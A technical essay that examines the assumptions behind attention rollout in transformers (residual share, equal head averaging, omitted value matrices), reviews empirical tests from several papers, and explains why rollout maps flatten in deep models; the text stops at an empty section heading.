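# The assumptions built into attention rollout, and why its maps smooth out in deep transformers

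## What attention rollout computes and what it leaves out

Attention rollout estimates how much each piece of a transformer's input contributes to the vectors the model later computes. The transformer is the neural network architecture behind most current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, or square patches of an image), represents each token by a vector, and revises all the vectors in a series of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of the others, in proportions set by numerical weights. These weights are easy to extract and plot, so people often use them to interpret models.

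The attention weights in a given layer apply to the vectors entering that layer, which after the first layer are no longer the input tokens. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of the word "key" may hold material from the whole sentence, so we can infer little about the word itself from a large weight on that position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to address this. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, so that weights on intermediate vectors become weights on the original tokens. The result is a table, and each row can be shown as a heat map over the sentence or image. The method is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image classifiers, and *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026)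 applies it to a small two-layer model.

Attention rollout is convenient because it uses only the attention weights, but it makes strong assumptions about everything else in the layer. In a deep model, the rows of the table it produces also tend to become alike, until the heat map looks much the same whichever token you examine. Both problems start with how rollout replaces a whole layer with a table of weights.

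### One transformer layer

A layer takes n tokens with vectors x_1 to x_n, each a list of d numbers. It applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token i, head h computes a query vector, compares it with the key vector of every token j, and turns the resulting scores into non-negative weights A_h(i,j) that sum to one over j. These weights determine how much token i reads from each token j, and they form row i of the head's attention matrix A_h. A matrix with such rows is called row-stochastic.

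The weights determine how much token i takes from token j, but not what it takes. The head multiplies x_j by a value matrix V_h to get a value vector, which usually has far fewer dimensions than x_j. It then sums the value vectors according to the weights, and an output projection O_h maps the sum back to the full dimension. V_h and O_h affect the result only through their product, W_h = O_h V_h. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this separation, in which A_h mixes across tokens and W_h acts on each token's vector by itself.

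The layer then adds the heads' output to the vector that was already there. This addition is the residual connection, and it carries each token's vector forward unchanged alongside the update. The full attention update for token i is

x_i′ = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i,j) W_h x_j

Biases are missing from the formula because they add the same vector to every token, as the weights in each row sum to one.

After attention, the MLP passes each token's vector separately through two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and adds the result through another residual connection. Layers also normalise vectors, typically by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Early transformers normalised after each block, but modern ones normalise before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language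 Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. In modern transformers, the x_j inside the sum is therefore a normalised vector, while the x_i in front of the sum is not.

The usual reason for leaving out the MLP and normalisation is that neither moves anything from one token to another. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) defend the method by arguing that attention is the component that explicitly governs exchange between tokens. They add that attention matrices alone cannot describe how the vectors evolve.

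### From the full update to ½(I + A)

The 2020 paper derives rollout in two lines. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as the token vectors plus the attention matrix times the token vectors. They then factor out the vectors to get I plus the attention matrix, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and rescale the result. Most of the simplification happens before the first line, which already omits W_h, so starting from the full update is more instructive.

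Suppose that every W_h is the same multiple of the identity, cI. A head then copies whole token vectors, scaled by c, instead of value vectors. With H heads, the sum over heads of A_h(i,j) is H times their average, which from here on is simply A. The update becomes

x_i′ = x_i + cH Σ_j A(i,j) x_j

In this derivation, the assumption about W_h already implies averaging the heads. If all heads copy the same thing, only their average attention can matter.

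Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and the update reads X′ = (I + cH·A)X. The rows of I + cH·A sum to 1 + cH. Dividing by that number makes them sum to one and gives

(1−λ)I + λA, with λ = cH/(1 + cH)

The attention share λ is the weight that attention gets against the residual connection. Rollout corresponds to c = 1/H, so λ is one half and the rollout factor for the layer is ½(I + A). The algebra gives no reason to prefer c = 1/H, which results from giving the attention matrix a coefficient of one in the update.

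The last step is to drop the MLP and normalisation, which leaves a single n × n table for the layer. The actual attention block had one such table per head, each paired with a d × d matrix W_h that could rotate, shrink, erase or reverse what the head copied. Reversal in particular cannot appear in the single table, because every entry of ½(I + A) is non-negative. A head that subtracts a token's content still adds to that token's score.

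### The product and its paths

To get from one layer to the whole model, rollout starts with R_0 = I and repeats

R_l = ½(I + A_l) R_(l−1)

where A_l is the head-averaged attention matrix of layer l. After L layers, R_L is the rollout map: the product of all rollout factors, with the last layer on the left. A product of row-stochastic matrices is again row-stochastic, so each row of the map is a set of shares. The entry R_L(i,j) is the share of token i's final vector that rollout credits to input token j. Some users skip the rescaling and multiply the matrices I + A, as *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* does. Every entry is then 2^L times as large and the proportions stay the same.

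Abnar and Zuidema explain the multiplication as a sum over paths. Each token at each layer is a point, joined by a line to every point one layer below, and each line is weighted by the corresponding entry of the rollout factor. The weight of a path from a token in a late layer down to an input token is the product of the entries along it, and the rollout score is the sum of the weights of all paths between the two. With ten tokens and six layers, there are 100,000 such paths for each pair, which matrix multiplication adds up without listing them.

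An example with two tokens and two layers can be checked by hand. In layer 1, token 1 attends mostly to itself, and token 2 attends somewhat more to itself than to token 1. In layer 2, each token attends equally to both.

| Matrix | Row of token 1 | Row of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Rollout factor, layer 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
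| Rollout factor, layer 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Rollout map | 0.725, 0.275 | 0.375, 0.625 |

The entry 0.725 is the sum of the weights of two paths. One stays at token 1 and has weight 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. The other goes from token 1 to token 2 and back to token 1, with weight 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Multiplying out the two factors gives the map as ¼(I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1). For the same entry, the terms in the bracket are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 2.9, and a quarter of that is 0.725. About a third of the score therefore comes from I, the term that involves neither layer's attention. A_2 and A_2A_1 each have two identical rows, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) respectively, so any difference between token 1's row and token 2's in the finished map comes through layer 2's residual connection. Layer 2's raw attention alone would make the two input tokens seem equally important to both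 token 1 and token 2.

### When the result is exact

There is a model for which the rollout map is correct. Attention weights depend on the token vectors through the queries and keys, so a transformer is not linear in its input even without MLPs. To get a linear model, Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model once, recording its attention matrices, then running it again with those matrices frozen. The second run is linear in the token vectors. For two layers, its output is the sum of the original vectors, a term for each head, and a term for each pair of heads with one in each layer. In each pair's term, the product of the two attention matrices mixes the tokens, and the product of the two W matrices transforms the vectors.

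Rollout has the same expansion without the W matrices, so the map is exact if the attention weights stay fixed at their values for the given input, the MLPs and normalisation do nothing, and every W_h equals the identity divided by the number of heads. The final vectors are then 2^L times the rollout map applied to the input vectors, and each row of the map gives the true proportions in which the input vectors are mixed. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, uses a rescaled version of this model, where each layer only multiplies the token vectors by the rollout factor, and presents it as a modelling choice rather than a theorem.

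An ordinary multi-head transformer cannot meet the condition on W_h. With vectors of 128 numbers and 8 heads, the usual design gives each head value vectors of 16 numbers. W_h therefore passes 128 dimensions through 16, so it cannot be a multiple of the identity on the full space. If all heads had the same attention matrix and their W_h summed to the identity, the update would again be x_i plus the attention-weighted average of the token vectors. But identical attention in every head would remove much of the reason for having several.

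It is also worth being clear about what exactness would buy. In the exact case, R_L(i,j) is the coefficient of input vector x_j in the final vector of token i. It is not the change in the model's answer if someone replaces token j. Replacing the token would change the attention weights as well, and the classifier that reads the final vector may depend heavily on some directions in it and hardly at all on others. Rollout has no access to that last step. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* notes, the map is the same regardless of which class scores highest. Biccari and colleagues accordingly treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention propagates, and decline to call it a causal explanation or a faithful attribution of the complete model. (Faithfulness here means how well an attribution map agrees with what changes the model's output when someone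 alters the input.)

### The evidence in the 2020 paper

Abnar and Zuidema tested whether a map built on such assumptions is still useful, using a task with a known right answer. The model sees a sentence up to its verb and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", it should rely on "key" and not on "cabinets". They trained a transformer encoder with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. The classifier reads the final vector of a special CLS token, so the relevant row of the rollout map is the one for CLS. The encoder had no causal mask, which in decoder models restricts each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. They warned that in decoders, rollout would be biased towards the first tokens.

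For comparison, they used importance scores that do not come from attention, mainly blank-out, which replaces one input token at a time with an "unknown" symbol and records how much the probability of the correct class changes. They also used input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a token's vector. On 2,000 test samples, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between these scores and the attention-based ones, where 1 means the same order of tokens and 0 means no relation. The correlations with blank-out were as follows.

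| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At layer 6, rollout scores 0.71 and raw attention scores 0.29, so rollout is a real improvement over reading off the last layer. But the last layer is a weak baseline, because raw attention in this model is almost uniform above layer three in the examples the paper plots. Raw attention in the first layer scores 0.69, almost the same as the full rollout, without multiplying any attention matrices.

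In the first row of the table, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, yet the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32. Halving the attention weights cannot change their order, so the fall must come from the weight of CLS on itself, which the identity matrix raises to at least one half and so moves to the top of the ranking. This guaranteed minimum halves with every further layer. Some of rollout's later rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore occur because the effect of its own correction for the residual connection fades, though the paper does not isolate this effect.

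Rollout's advantage is smaller when the maps are scored against input gradients. At layer 6, it scores 0.54 and raw attention scores 0.46, but raw attention scores 0.53 at layer 1. The scores vary widely throughout. The paper reports ±0.24 for rollout's 0.71, presumably a standard deviation over the samples, so the map for any one sentence can be much better or worse than the average suggests.

Rollout did much worse on a pretrained model. The test used DistilBERT, a compact language encoder, fine-tuned on the film-review sentiment dataset SST-2. At the last layer, rollout's correlation with input gradients was about 0.13 and raw attention's was 0.09. Both are close to zero, which matters more than the gap between them. That gap of 0.04 is hard to tell from noise, since the test used only 100 samples and each correlation had a spread of about 0.2.

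*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) later tested rollout on verb agreement with BERT, a larger pretrained encoder, and a different measure. This measure, called comprehensiveness, is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the tokens a method ranks highest are removed. The drop was 0.108 for rollout and between 0.279 and 0.317 for five gradient-based scores. Rollout came last of eight methods on this test, and last in all five of the other combinations of model and dataset in the comparison. The paper was introducing a rival method, so its comparison calls for some caution, but rollout also lost to the gradient scores, which were existing baselines. Comprehensiveness also differs from a correlation over the whole ranking, which can be fairly high even when the few tokens at the top are wrong.

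Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because they were making "many simplifying assumptions", and they judged rollout the less reliable of the two methods in their paper. The other, attention flow, treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and scores an input token by the largest flow the network of pipes can carry between it and the later token. A single path then counts for its smallest weight, not the product of its weights as in rollout.

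Their explanation was that rollout treats the weights as exact proportions, which doesn't help when the weights are only approximate to begin with. The results partly support this. At layer 3, flow has a correlation of 0.70 with blank-out, compared with 0.51 for rollout. At layer 6, flow correlates better with gradients (0.61 to 0.54), but the two are level on blank-out. In one of the paper's two pronoun examples for BERT, only flow agreed with the model's prediction.

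Flow is slower than rollout. By the paper's estimate, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. Ferrando and colleagues report in their primer that researchers seldom use flow for this reason, while rollout has become a common way to combine per-layer scores, including scores that correct some of rollout's original assumptions.

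## The identity matrix that stands for the residual connection

The rollout factor ½(I + A) implies that half of a token's new vector comes from the token itself and half from attention, for every layer, token and input. Transformers don't enforce this split. The actual shares depend on the sizes of the existing vector and the attention update. One half is reasonable when the two are equally long, but an update a tenth as long as the existing vector changes it only slightly.

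An error in this figure compounds, because rollout uses it once per layer.

### How many attention steps a path takes

Each rollout factor offers a choice between I, which skips the layer's attention, and A_l, which takes one step through it. Multiplying out all L factors gives one term for every possible set of choices:

R_L = 2^(−L) Σ_S Π_(l in S) A_l

Here S runs over all subsets of the layers, and each product keeps later layers on the left. The empty subset gives I. Two layers give the four-term expansion from the worked example above, and 12 layers give 4,096 terms.

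A product of attention matrices is row-stochastic, so each term contributes 2^(−L) to each row's sum. The share of a row's credit that has gone through exactly k attention steps is therefore the number of ways to choose k of the L layers, divided by 2^L. This is the binomial distribution for L fair coin tosses, which has mean L/2, so in a 12-layer model rollout assumes that credit has gone through six attention steps on average.

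For a general attention share λ, the coin is biased. A subset of k layers then has weight λ^k (1−λ)^(L−k), and the mean number of steps is λL. This makes a large difference over 12 layers:

| Attention steps on the path | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00024 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| One | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Two | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Three or more | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
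| Mean number of steps | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The path that never uses attention connects a token's final vector directly to the same token in the input. Over 12 layers, its weight is more than a thousand times larger at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, this path alone guarantees a token more than a quarter of the total weight in its own final vector. At λ = 0.5, it guarantees only about a fortieth of the 0.01 that each token would get from an even split across a 100-token text. Whether a 12-layer map shows tokens keeping their identity or blending into their context therefore depends heavily on λ, which rollout does not measure.

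Abnar and Zuidema note that the residual connections fade in the higher layers of their rollout maps. This happens in any model when λ is fixed at one half, so it isn't evidence of how the model treats its tokens.

The shares may also differ between layers. Each layer then has its own coin, the mean number of attention steps is the sum of the λ_l, and the path without attention has the product of all the (1−λ_l) as its weight. (Smaller shares also slow the convergence of the map's rows.)

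Tokens usually attend to themselves, which adds to the self-weight from the identity matrix. The diagonal entry of the rollout factor is ½(1 + A(i,i)). If a token gives itself half of its attention in every layer, its self-weight is 0.75 per layer. The paths that stay at that token for all 12 layers then have a total weight of 0.03, about 130 times the weight of the pure residual path.

The factor would have the same row if λ were 0.25 and the token never attended to itself. The factor therefore doesn't separate the residual connection from the token's attention to itself, although only the latter passes the vector through the matrices W_h.

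### The share measured in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, objected that rollout's equal split had no justification, and measured the actual split. They studied 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, encoders that learn by filling in masked words. The models came in several sizes and included 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds.

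Their method splits a token's vector after the attention block into a sum of vectors, one from each token. The split is exact when the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor are held at their values from the actual run. They then add up the vectors from all other tokens and divide the length of that sum by the same length plus the length of the token's own part. The result is the mixing ratio. The token's own part includes both the residual connection and its attention to itself, so the ratio's counterpart in rollout is λ(1 − A(i,i)), which is slightly less than λ.

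They computed the ratio in five ways on 992 Wikipedia passages. The table gives the mean percentage over tokens and layers, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1 (45.0–100.0) | 95.8 (3.8–100.0) |
| Attention, by vector length | 85.2 (4.9–100.0) | 84.4 (13.8–100.0) |
| Rollout's ½(I + A) | 48.6 (22.5–50.0) | 47.9 (1.9–50.0) |
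| Attention and residual connection, by vector length | 22.3 (2.0–65.7) | 19.6 (1.8–69.9) |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8 (1.3–61.3) | 16.2 (1.5–73.4) |

Rollout's ratio of 48.6% is about 2.6 times the average of 18.8% from the full calculation. If every layer of BERT-base had a ratio of 18.8%, the paths that stay at one token through all 12 layers would have a weight of about 0.08. At 48.6%, the weight would be about 0.0003.

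Rollout's ratio can't exceed 50%, and its mean is just below that limit because these models give little attention to the token itself. The measured ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so rollout even understates the role of attention for some tokens in some layers. A better constant would correct the average but wouldn't capture this variation.

Part of the spread is systematic. The ratio tends to fall with depth, with a rank correlation between layer number and average ratio of −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, masked tokens have ratios of 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall, which makes sense because the model has to predict a masked word from its context. Common words also tend to take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base and BERT-large, but this pattern is inconsistent in the smaller BERT models.

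The low average is stable across datasets and training runs. It was between 18.3% and 18.8% for BERT-base on all four datasets, and the 25 retrained copies averaged 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But it varies with model size, from 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large to 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny. Rollout's assumed 50% is therefore closest to the measured average in the model with the fewest layers, where the error also compounds least.

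Kobayashi and colleagues offer two reasons why the update is so small even though the layer adds it at full strength. They estimate that the value and output matrices together shorten a random vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but lengthen it by a factor of 1.86 in BERT-tiny. They also cite their earlier finding that heads often put large weights on tokens whose transformed vectors are short. The first reason can't fully explain the small update, because the same estimate for RoBERTa-base is 1.30, a lengthening, yet that model's ratio is only 16.2%. Averaging also shortens the update, since the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length.

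These numbers are from older encoders, and I would not assume that 18.8% holds for a current language model, because BERT's training task favours preserving the input. Most input tokens are unmasked and correct, so BERT mostly has to reproduce what it received, whereas a decoder has to turn each token's vector into a prediction of the next token.

Vector length is also a crude measure of how much of a token survives. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the vectors of different tokens in one text lie fairly close together in BERT. A long residual vector may therefore consist partly of material that all the tokens share, which does little to preserve any one token's identity. However, earlier work that they cite gives some independent support for low mixing. It found that the input token can often be predicted from BERT's hidden vector at the same position, especially in the shallower layers.

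### Measuring λ with and without direction

The most extensive measurements for decoders come from an earlier version of *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026). It estimated λ for each layer as the length of the attention update divided by the sum of that length and the length of the vectors entering the layer. The measurements used 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each and five BLOOM, MPT and Falcon language models with 30 to 70 layers. In most of the models, the attention share fell with depth, as it did in BERT and RoBERTa. Most of the attention steps in tracing credit through these models would then occur in the early layers, whereas rollout spreads the steps evenly across layers.

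A ratio of lengths ignores direction. Suppose the existing vector r has length 1 and the update a has length 0.5. The ratio is one third whether the update reinforces the vector, points off at a right angle, or cancels half of it. The current version of the paper therefore uses a different definition:

λ = [‖a‖ + (‖r + a‖ − ‖r‖)] / (2‖r + a‖)

The double bars stand for length. The formula is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result between contributors. It averages the length attention adds if it comes first, ‖a‖, with the length it adds if it comes after the residual, ‖r + a‖ − ‖r‖, then divides by the length of the sum, ‖r + a‖. In the example, λ is 0.33 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.28 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

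Both definitions give one half exactly when the update and the existing vector have the same length, whatever their directions. If the update is shorter, the Shapley version is never larger than the plain ratio, because ‖r + a‖ cannot exceed ‖r‖ + ‖a‖. The update usually is shorter, so accounting for direction moves λ further from the one half that rollout assumes.

The Shapley version also handles opposing updates oddly. An update that cancels half of the token's vector gets λ = 0, as if attention had no effect. This is defensible because everything that remains comes from the token, but it hides a large change. And if an opposing update grows from slightly shorter than the vector to slightly longer, λ jumps from 0 to 1. Both problems arise because a share between 0 and 1 cannot represent subtraction.

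### Whether a measured λ improves the map

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the alternatives on ten decoders. For each model, they computed how much credit rollout gives each position in a 256-token text when explaining the last token. They compared this profile with one from input gradients, averaging both over many texts. The distance between two profiles is the average distance credit would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The table averages their results on web texts over two groups of five models.

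| Attention share | BLOOM, MPT and Falcon | Qwen and SmolLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fixed at ½ | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Measured, ratio of lengths | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Measured, Shapley version | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Adding the identity matrix with a weight of one half brings almost no improvement over leaving out the residual connection. This is less surprising given the binomial distribution of attention steps, since credit in a 30-layer model with λ = ½ still goes through 15 of them on average. Shares measured only from the model's forward computation, without fitting to the gradients, do far better. Too large a share moves credit towards the start of the text, which accounts for much of the gap.

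The choice between the two measured versions is less clear. The Shapley version is better in all five Qwen and SmolLM models, but the plain ratio is better in three of the other five. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, the fixed half comes close to the Shapley version in the smaller BLOOM and MPT models and in Falcon, with distances of 0.15 to 0.20 compared with 0.14 to 0.16. In the other seven models, it is much worse, at 0.45 to 0.74 compared with 0.04 to 0.16.

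Comparing against blank-out instead of gradients gave a similar result. On the 256-token web texts, the average distance from the blank-out profiles was 0.63 for the fixed half and 0.10 for the Shapley version. The gradient and blank-out profiles differed from each other by 0.06, so the Shapley version's remaining error is not much larger than the disagreement between the two reference measures.

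These tests concern average credit by position, which is much easier to get right than the importance of individual words in a particular sentence. They also use nonstandard attention matrices. For BLOOM, MPT and Falcon, the rollout uses the weights that result when only the distance between tokens counts, and for Qwen and SmolLM it uses weights that take the value vectors into account. The comparison between values of λ is still fair, because every row of the table uses the same matrices. But it doesn't show that using a measured λ in ordinary rollout would make the heat map for one sentence accurate.

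### Models that scale the update

Some architectures explicitly control the size of the update. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, uses LayerScale, which multiplies each dimension of the attention output by a learned factor before the layer adds it to the residual. If training makes these factors small, attention contributes little. Rollout still uses ½(I + A) for the layer, because the attention matrix A is computed before the scaling. A model without LayerScale can have the same problem, since it can shrink its updates just as well by learning a smaller output projection O_h.

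Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention update in six trained decoders by 0.8 or 1.2, which resembles a crude LayerScale. Before looking at the results, they used the Shapley formula to predict how the credit on the first 26 and the last 26 of 256 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right sign, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

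The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate. For the smaller BLOOM model with updates scaled by 0.8, the formula predicted that the last 26 tokens would gain 8.4 percentage points, but they gained 2.3. The prediction uses the original attention matrices, but in the model, a smaller update in one layer changes the vectors that later layers use to compute attention. With the original matrices, standard rollout would predict no change from the scaling.

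### A two-layer model where the half matters little

The assumption does less harm in a shallow network. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, trained a transformer with two layers and two heads that correctly predicted 87.7% of the monkeys' turns at junctions in the game. When they applied rollout to the CLS token, the parts of the maze with the highest scores tended to be close to where the monkeys were looking.

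To interpret the scores, they expanded the product. The identity term I contributes only to CLS's score for itself, so the CLS row over the 224 patches of the maze comes from ¼(A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1). They found that A_2A_1 had a much smaller vector norm than the other two terms, and that dropping it left the scores almost perfectly correlated with the originals. They could therefore study the two layers' attention separately.

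However, a row with a small norm can still have a large total. The norm of a row that sums to one is 1 if all the weight is on one patch, but only about 0.07 if the weight is spread evenly over 224 patches. So the product term may hold a lot of credit and still barely change the ranking, because it adds nearly the same amount to every patch.

Without that term, the row becomes λ(1−λ)(A_1 + A_2) when both layers have the same λ, so changing λ rescales every score by the same factor and doesn't affect the comparison between patches. This no longer holds if the layers have different shares. With λ = 0.3 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, A_1 gets a weight of 0.27 and A_2 a weight of 0.07, so the first layer's attention counts almost four times as much as the second's. Lin and colleagues did not measure the shares, and their scores weight the two layers equally.

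## Averaging all attention heads equally

In the rollout factor ½(I + A), A is a plain average over the layer's heads, so each of the 12 heads in a BERT-base layer counts for one twelfth. A better value for λ changes how much attention enters the factor, but not how the heads are averaged. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads "for simplicity", and all their reported results use the average.

Heads contribute unequally because each one transforms token vectors with its own matrix W_h. Suppose two heads each give token j a weight of 0.5, but W_1 x_j is ten times as long as W_2 x_j. The first head then adds ten times as much to the receiving token's vector, but rollout weights both heads equally. If W_1 x_j and W_2 x_j are equal and opposite, the two heads' contributions from token j cancel, but their average weight is still 0.5.

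It is possible to write down exactly what the average loses. Token j's vector reaches token i through the combined matrix Σ_h A_h(i,j) W_h. With W̄ as the mean of the W_h, this splits into two terms:

Σ_h A_h(i,j) W_h = H·A(i,j) W̄ + Σ_h [A_h(i,j) − A(i,j)] [W_h − W̄]

The first term needs only the head-averaged attention. The second is a covariance, up to a factor of H. It is large when the heads that attend most to token j copy something different from what the other heads copy. It vanishes if all heads attend the same way, all copy the same thing, or the differences cancel.

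Some evidence suggests that trained heads differ in importance. *GMAR* (2025), which weights heads by gradients, reports that heads in the same layer often differ notably in their contributions. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes one head in a model's first layer in which every image patch attends strongly to itself. Two other heads had similar patterns but were less important. Their patches sometimes attended only weakly to themselves, and the heads behaved less consistently across images. So even heads with similar attention patterns may deserve different weights.

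### Every sequence of heads counts the same

Over several layers, the average makes a further assumption. Writing each layer's A as an average over its heads and multiplying out gives

A_L ⋯ A_1 = H^(−L) Σ A_(L,h_L) ⋯ A_(1,h_1)

where the sum runs over every way of choosing one head h_l in each layer l. This is the part of the rollout map that takes an attention step in every layer. A part that takes steps in only k layers splits into H^k sequences in the same way. For 12 layers of 12 heads, there are about 8.9 trillion sequences that use every layer, and rollout weights them all alike.

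In the frozen-attention model of Elhage and colleagues, each two-layer sequence also includes the product O_2 V_2 O_1 V_1, where the subscripts refer to the chosen head in each layer. V_2 O_1 determines how much of the first head's output the second head picks up. If V_2 maps all of that output to zero, the sequence contributes nothing, however large its attention weights.

A later head normally discards some of an earlier head's output. If V_2 keeps 16 of 128 dimensions, a randomly oriented output loses seven eighths of its squared length on average. Depending on how training aligns a particular pair of heads, the loss can range from almost nothing to everything.

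For example, suppose that in layer 1, head a copies from "key" and head b copies from "cabinets", both into the vector of the same later token. In layer 2, heads c and d both attend to that token, but c picks up only what a wrote and d only what b wrote. The model then uses two sequences of heads, a–c and b–d. Rollout also counts a–d and b–c, so its maps for c and d both give "key" and "cabinets" equal weight.

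Giving each head its own weight cannot fix this. Each sequence of heads would be weighted by the product of its heads' weights, so if a–c and b–d both get positive weight, a–d and b–c do too. Separate weights would help with dilution, which is a simpler problem. If only one of 12 heads matters in each of three layers, the sequence through those three heads gets 1/1,728 of the credit given to paths that take attention steps in all three layers.

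Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, avoid averaging the heads by running a separate rollout for each head number, one using head 1 in every layer, another using head 2, and so on. This keeps 12 of the 8.9 trillion head sequences that use every layer. The selection is arbitrary because it depends on how the heads are numbered. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so renumbering them (together with their W_h) changes which matrices this method multiplies but leaves the model unchanged.

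Their maps still did slightly better than standard rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings. The correlation with where people looked was 0.45, compared with 0.41 for rollout. In a test that deletes the highest-ranked patches first, where lower is better, their maps scored 0.323 and rollout scored 0.345, with a spread of about 0.17. But the method also keeps only unusually high values in each head's map and weights the heads by their largest value, so the gain may have nothing to do with keeping the heads separate.

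### One head on a word, one on a separator

Even within a single layer, the average can describe a pattern that no head has. For example, one token's attention may go mainly to "key" rather than "cabinets" in head 1, and almost entirely to the separator, the special token that marks the end of a text in models such as BERT, in head 2. The average of these two heads shows attention divided between "key" and the separator, although neither head divides it that way.

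The last two rows of the table show what the true shares could be, measured by the length of the copied vectors. In these examples, one head's transformed vectors are all ten times as long as the other's, and all the vectors point the same way, so their lengths add.

| | "key" | "cabinets" | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Head 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
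| Maximum, rescaled to sum to one | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| Minimum, rescaled to sum to one | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| True shares if head 1's vectors are longer | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| True shares if head 2's vectors are longer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The mean divides the credit evenly between "key" and the separator, although neither head does so. If head 1's vectors are longer, the mean understates "key" by almost half and makes the separator look more than four times as important as it is. If head 2's are longer, the errors are the other way round. The mean is the same in both cases, so a reader of the map can't tell which one applies. (The first case is probably more common, because heads often copy very short vectors from separators.)

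### How averaging flattens the map

Averaging can also make the rows of the attention matrix more alike before any multiplication across layers. The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how different the rows are. It is half the largest summed absolute difference between two rows, so it is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some two rows do not overlap. For an average over heads,

κ(A) ≤ (1/H) Σ_h κ(A_h)

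as Rola notes. The difference between two rows of A is the average of the corresponding differences in the heads. Where one head's difference is positive and another's is negative, they partly cancel. Averaging can reduce the differences between rows in this way, but it can't make them larger than they are in the heads on average.

Averaging can completely erase the selectivity of individual heads. Suppose there are four tokens and four heads, and each head sends all of a token's attention to a single token. The first head picks the token itself, and the second, third and fourth pick the tokens one, two and three places ahead, wrapping around to the start of the text after the last token. Every head has κ = 1, but their average gives each token a weight of 0.25 on all four tokens, so the average has κ = 0.

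Adding the identity matrix does not undo this. The factor ½(I + A_h) for any one of these heads still has κ = 1, but the factor for their average has κ = 0.5. After 12 such layers, the rollout map has κ = 0.00024, and its rows are nearly identical.

Whether this flattening is an error depends on what the heads write. If they all copy information in the same way, each token receives an equal mixture of the four tokens. But suppose each head writes to its own quarter of the output vector. Token 1's update then contains tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and token 2's contains 2, 3, 4 and 1. The two updates differ, and later layers can use the difference, but the averaged attention matrix has the same row for both tokens.

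The inequality applies to any averaging, and Rola measured the effect of averaging over images. In DINOv2-B, the median κ for single images ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 across layers. When Rola averaged each layer's attention over the images before computing κ, the range was 0.19 to 0.78. The attention matrices had already been averaged over heads, so these values do not measure how much head averaging removes.

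### What the check on individual heads covers

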